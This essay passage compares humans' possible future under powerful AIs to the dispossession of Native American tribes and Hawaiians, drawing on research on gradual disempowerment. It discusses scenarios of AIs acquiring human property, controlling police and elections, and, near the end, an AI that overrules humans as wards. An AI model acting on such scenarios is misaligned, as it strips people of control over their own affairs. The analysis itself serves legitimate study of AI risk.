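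The history of the tribes suggests that human property would be safest if AIs held the same kind. Humans who owned shares in the same companies as AIs would be like the Russian company with its ordinary contract, while humans with a reserve of their own would be more like the Tee-Hit-Ton, whose kind of title only Native people held. But ordinary property is also easier to lose lawfully, as many Indians found after allotment. AIs that were much better than humans at bargaining, lending and drafting contracts might acquire most human property through sales and unpaid debts, without attacking the property system.

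## Human votes, lawyers and allies in a state run by AIs

Humans who had sold most of their property or lost it to debt might still hope to vote for better laws. They would start from a much stronger position than the Cherokee or the Kiowa did, because today humans are the only citizens, voters, judges and lawyers. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states could make AIs legal persons but should not do so yet, partly because companies could then blame harm they had caused on a machine that owns nothing. He calls personhood "a political achievement", which women and Indigenous peoples had to struggle for, and warns that the question could one day be whether AIs recognize humans.

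Humans could also keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this outcome and counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. Britain's monarchs, for example, still appoint the prime minister and approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused an act since 1708. Their loss of power was visible at the time, though, because Parliament fought and beheaded one king and another fled the country.

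Hawaii is a closer precedent. In the early nineteenth century Native Hawaiians were the full members of their own kingdom, which later let foreigners buy land and made some of them ministers. By the 1880s disease and immigration had reduced Hawaiians to about half the population. In 1887 an armed group, mostly of American and European descent, forced King Kalākaua to sign a new constitution. Under it, Hawaiians kept their king and country but lost control of both. The constitution gave the vote to American and European residents who were not citizens, and it set a property or income test for upper house voters that most Hawaiians could not meet.

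### What states need from their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that humans could lose their influence without any such confrontation. In their account, states serve their citizens only partly because of elections. States have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so rulers have had reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. The paper's examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships invested in schooling and the rule of law, which helped make both democracies two generations later. Even a dictator needs police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order.

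If AIs did the work of the state, a government would lose less by ignoring its people, and the people would have fewer ways to stop it. AI police might stop a protest before it began. Elections could go on as before, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. As AIs wrote and interpreted more of the law, it might become too complex for people to follow without an AI's help.

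The history of the Indian nations fits this argument fairly well. For most of the nineteenth century the United States had little use for their labor, collected few taxes from them and wanted their land. When it needed soldiers in the First World War, Native service helped win support for citizenship. Slavery is evidence against the argument, because the southern states depended on enslaved workers but gave them almost no rights. Being needed probably protects people only if they can refuse.

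Humans might be worse off than the tribes in two ways. A Native man whose tribe had lost its land could still take a job, join the army or study law, so the country could come to need him. Humans would have much less to offer if AIs did everything better and more cheaply. Humans might also be unable to learn the law. The Kiowa said that interpreters had misled them in 1892, but their grandchildren could read the statutes for themselves.

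Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to the present position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways than ever to make and share their art but remain marginal within the states around them. Tribes have regained some of their power in the last sixty years, which makes the comparison less bleak, but they did so in courts and legislatures where humans made the decisions.

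### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from a source other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial precedent. A government with oil revenue has less need to tax people, so they have less reason to take part in politics. It can also use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

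*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) applies the comparison to governments that would tax AI instead of workers. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens there get free public schooling and health care, and most live well by world standards, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Humans who lived on AI revenue might be equally comfortable and have equally little control over the government that supported them.

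Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports were less democratic than similar countries that did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other differences between the countries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no tendency toward authoritarianism as countries relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears in the same data, but only from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, oil harms democracy once the money goes straight to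 the government, as it would if a state lived on taxes from AI.

Norway is rich in oil and among the most democratic countries in the world. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites its petroleum fund, which invests the state's oil revenue for the public's long-run benefit, as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into something everyone shares. Norway had free elections and a competent civil service before it struck oil in 1969, which may explain its success. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to tax AI use while they still have a reason to. But Norway also taxes wages heavily, and Norwegians still run its ministries, police and army. Every oil state has needed human officials and soldiers, so the evidence from oil only shows what happens when a state needs less tax from its people.

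The United Arab Emirates and Qatar are closer to the case of humans among AIs. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work, while citizens get public jobs, housing help and other benefits. The economy could probably run without most of the citizens, yet they remain privileged. This is only partly encouraging for humans, because the ruling families belong to the citizen minority and the police can deport foreign workers who cause trouble. In a state run by AIs, the AIs would both do the work and staff the police.

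Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state run by AIs would gain economic leverage over humans who lived on its payments. Congress once used money this way to press the Menominee into accepting termination.

### Replies to the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that humans as a whole would become so dependent. He argues that if AIs can't keep wages, all income will go to the humans who own capital, and AIs can invest it for them. If AIs can keep wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. But he expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital, so everyone else would still rely on the owners or the state.

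Davidson makes a similar argument about political power. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would want to keep their positions, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power. They are also few enough to reach an agreement. He therefore thinks that most people might lose power to a small elite, but that the elite would keep it. He guesses that an outcome where all humans lose power even though AIs do what people want is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs that do not do what people want.

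Kulveit and colleagues would answer that even if every AI in a ministry followed its instructions, the ministry as a whole could drift away from what anyone wanted. The British crown offers some support for this, since it shows that a head of state can keep all the formal powers and lose the use of them. Even if Davidson is right, most people would be outside both the elite and its AIs, but their rulers would at least be human, would need the same food and air, and might have some sympathy for them.

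Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but none that would slow or reverse it. He thinks people would organize, pass laws or fight in response to what they expected AI to do to them, and that this conflict could change the course of events long before AIs were in charge.

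This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. In 1897 more than 21,000 people, most of them Native Hawaiians, signed a petition against annexation by the United States. The treaty of annexation then failed in the Senate, but the following year Congress annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. If they and Jedlička are both right, people could resist most effectively while governments still needed them.

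### An electorate of humans and AIs

So far only humans vote. If AIs could vote too, humans, like any small bloc, would decide an election only when the other voters were closely divided. Suppose a country has 200 million human voters and 2 billion AI voters. If all the humans vote together, they decide the result only when the AIs split more evenly than 1.1 billion to 900 million, or 55 to 45. If a quarter of the humans vote the other way, the human majority is only 100 million votes, and the AIs must split more evenly than 52.5 to 47.5. With 20 billion AIs, even a united human bloc would need a split closer than 50.5 to 49.5.

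Settlers took decades to outnumber the Māori, but AIs could multiply as fast as someone could supply the computers. Copies of one AI might also vote alike. Suppose the 2 billion AIs are copies of five systems, with 400 million copies of each, and all the copies of a system vote the same way. Their closest possible vote is three systems against two, or 1.2 billion to 800 million. The humans, one eleventh of the electorate, could never change the result. If there were four systems with 500 million copies each, the humans would decide every tie. Their influence would depend less on their numbers than on how many AI systems there were and how often those systems disagreed.

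Native people were a similar share of Arizona's population when they won the vote in 1948, and they could affect elections because other voters disagreed about many things. Native voters also wanted much of what other voters wanted, such as roads and schools, so politicians could often please both groups. AIs might have no use for schools or hospitals, but in a very rich economy these could cost so little that AI politicians would readily offer them to humans. Humans would probably find it much harder to win votes on who should have land and electricity.

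Humans could avoid being outvoted if the law let only humans vote, or reserved seats for them as New Zealand does for Māori. But Hawaiians lost control of their elections because other people had more guns, and a rule against AI voting would be no safer if AIs controlled the army. Humans might also elect too few of the officials who have power over them. Facchini, Knight and Testa found that in the American South, elected sheriffs responded to new Black voters but city police as a whole did not. Humans might similarly be able to vote out a president while unelected AIs went on assessing taxes and deciding whom to arrest.

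### AI counsel for humans

People who could not follow the law by themselves would need an AI to explain it and argue their cases. Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AIs. Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could solve many problems of oversight. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suspects that Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose power even if everyone has such an AI, and disagrees with that view.

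AI delegates might at least make it easier for people to act together. American tribes took more than a century to build organizations that could coordinate their lawsuits. Delegates could compare millions of people's complaints in a day, notice that the same official had wronged them all, and file the cases in the most promising order. This would give ordinary people the advantages that Galanter attributed to repeat players.

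A delegate is useful only if it works for its client. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) contrast a lawyer, who acts for one side only, with a go-between such as an online marketplace, which deals with both sides and takes a cut. Their model of a representative is the lawyer. They expect big technology companies to control most AI agents by default, because these companies already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI. Users will also find it hard to replace an agent that has years of information about them. The alternative they propose is an "agent advocate" that runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud and has no obligations to a platform. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own, common technical standards, and regulation to keep the platforms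 from shutting competitors out.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to a shopping assistant with hidden instructions to favor certain sellers. If the assistant leaves out a cheaper offer, it breaches the duty of loyalty, and the user suffers a legal harm even if he never finds out. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies this duty to the developer. A company owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candor, as a trustee would, if it designs an assistant to seem to act for them, invites them to rely on it for months and keeps the power to change it. The company can breach these duties without causing actual harm, and it cannot escape them just by disclaiming them in a contract.

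Lange leaves for later work what a developer should do when two users' interests conflict. Such conflicts are normal in lawsuits. A landlord and a tenant might both rely on copies of the same assistant, although a human law firm would ordinarily have to refuse to represent them both. A duty of loyalty also needs a court to enforce it. If AIs ran the courts and the developer, humans would be asking AIs to punish other AIs for disloyalty to humans.

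Present law does not even keep a person's conversations with an AI private. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read what the defendant, Bradley Heppner, and an AI platform had written to each other. He held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for material prepared for a lawsuit covered these exchanges (Rakoff 2026). Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that he ruled this way partly because AI tools have no law license and so cannot be anyone's lawyer. Other judges may disagree, but for now anyone who asks an AI for help against the government risks having the government read the conversation.

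Whoever licensed AI lawyers would also decide whether humans could hire them. The United States and Canada once gave officials a veto over lawyers for Indigenous claims, and an AI government that expected lawsuits from humans might do the same. A human's AI lawyer could also be much weaker than a ministry's if the ministry could afford newer models and far more computing power. Free access to computing would help humans, just as free lawyers helped Rosalind McClanahan in her tax case.

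Human clients would find it harder to judge their lawyers than the tribes did. John Ross could follow William Wirt's argument for the Cherokee, and many Native people later became lawyers themselves. A human might be unable to tell whether an AI lawyer was doing its best. He could ask a second AI to check the first, but he would have the same doubts about the second.

### AIs as allies

Someone who can't check his lawyer's work is safer with a lawyer that cares what happens to him. AIs that cared about humans could be full allies, insiders who notice an injury to humans and bring the case without being paid by them, as Thomas Tibbles did for Standing Bear. In the electorate of 2.2 billion, humans would need the votes of slightly more than 45 percent of the AIs for a majority. They would need far fewer allies to win in court, perhaps only one AI to argue the case and another to decide it,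 though someone would still have to carry out the ruling.

Davidson thinks the answer depends mostly on whether people succeed in shaping what AIs value. He calls an AI aligned if it serves human interests and tells people the truth, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to such AIs, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. He concedes that human wealth and formal power would protect people much less if AIs were misaligned.

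Hanson hopes that institutions can work without this, as do Salib and Goldstein, because AIs could have their own reasons to keep a law that also covers humans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that either well-behaved AIs or existing institutions would be enough. An AI that faithfully serves a company or a ministry is not necessarily a friend of the people it deals with. General Crook seems to have tipped off Tibbles, whereas an AI that was completely loyal to the army would have arrested the Ponca and told nobody. Kulveit and colleagues list as one attraction of AI officials that they would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. If governments choose AIs for that reason, the AIs with the most power over humans would tend to be those least likely to help them.

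Each view probably holds under different conditions. If AIs need a common law to protect themselves from one another, and cannot easily leave humans out of it, their feelings about humans matter less. If they can leave humans out at no risk to themselves, humans can rely on little except AIs that want to help. The tribes were often in the second position, which makes the values of AIs look more important than Hanson hoped.

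It helped the tribes that their allies were human. According to Tibbles, Standing Bear held out his hand in court and said that if he pierced it he would feel pain, as the judge would if he pierced his own. He was appealing to the judge's conscience and to the similarity of their bodies. An AI judge would have no such body, though it might still have something like a conscience. But humans sometimes protect creatures very unlike themselves, as California's voters did with caged hens.

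Humans have an advantage that the tribes lacked, because they can try to give AIs a concern for people before AIs have much power. The Cherokee had no say in what Samuel Worcester believed when he arrived among them. But the ability to shape what AIs care about could later work against humans. Georgia could imprison Worcester but not make him change his mind, whereas a government that disliked an AI's sympathy for humans might simply retrain it.

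An AI could also care about humans and still treat them as wards. Davidson thinks it will be reasonable to regard human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk, and compares relying on them to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. An AI that agreed might sincerely want humans to do well but overrule them whenever it thought they were wrong. The Indian Rights Association sincerely wanted the tribes to do well when it campaigned for allotment, but the tribes couldn't dismiss it, and humans might not be able to dismiss such an AI either.
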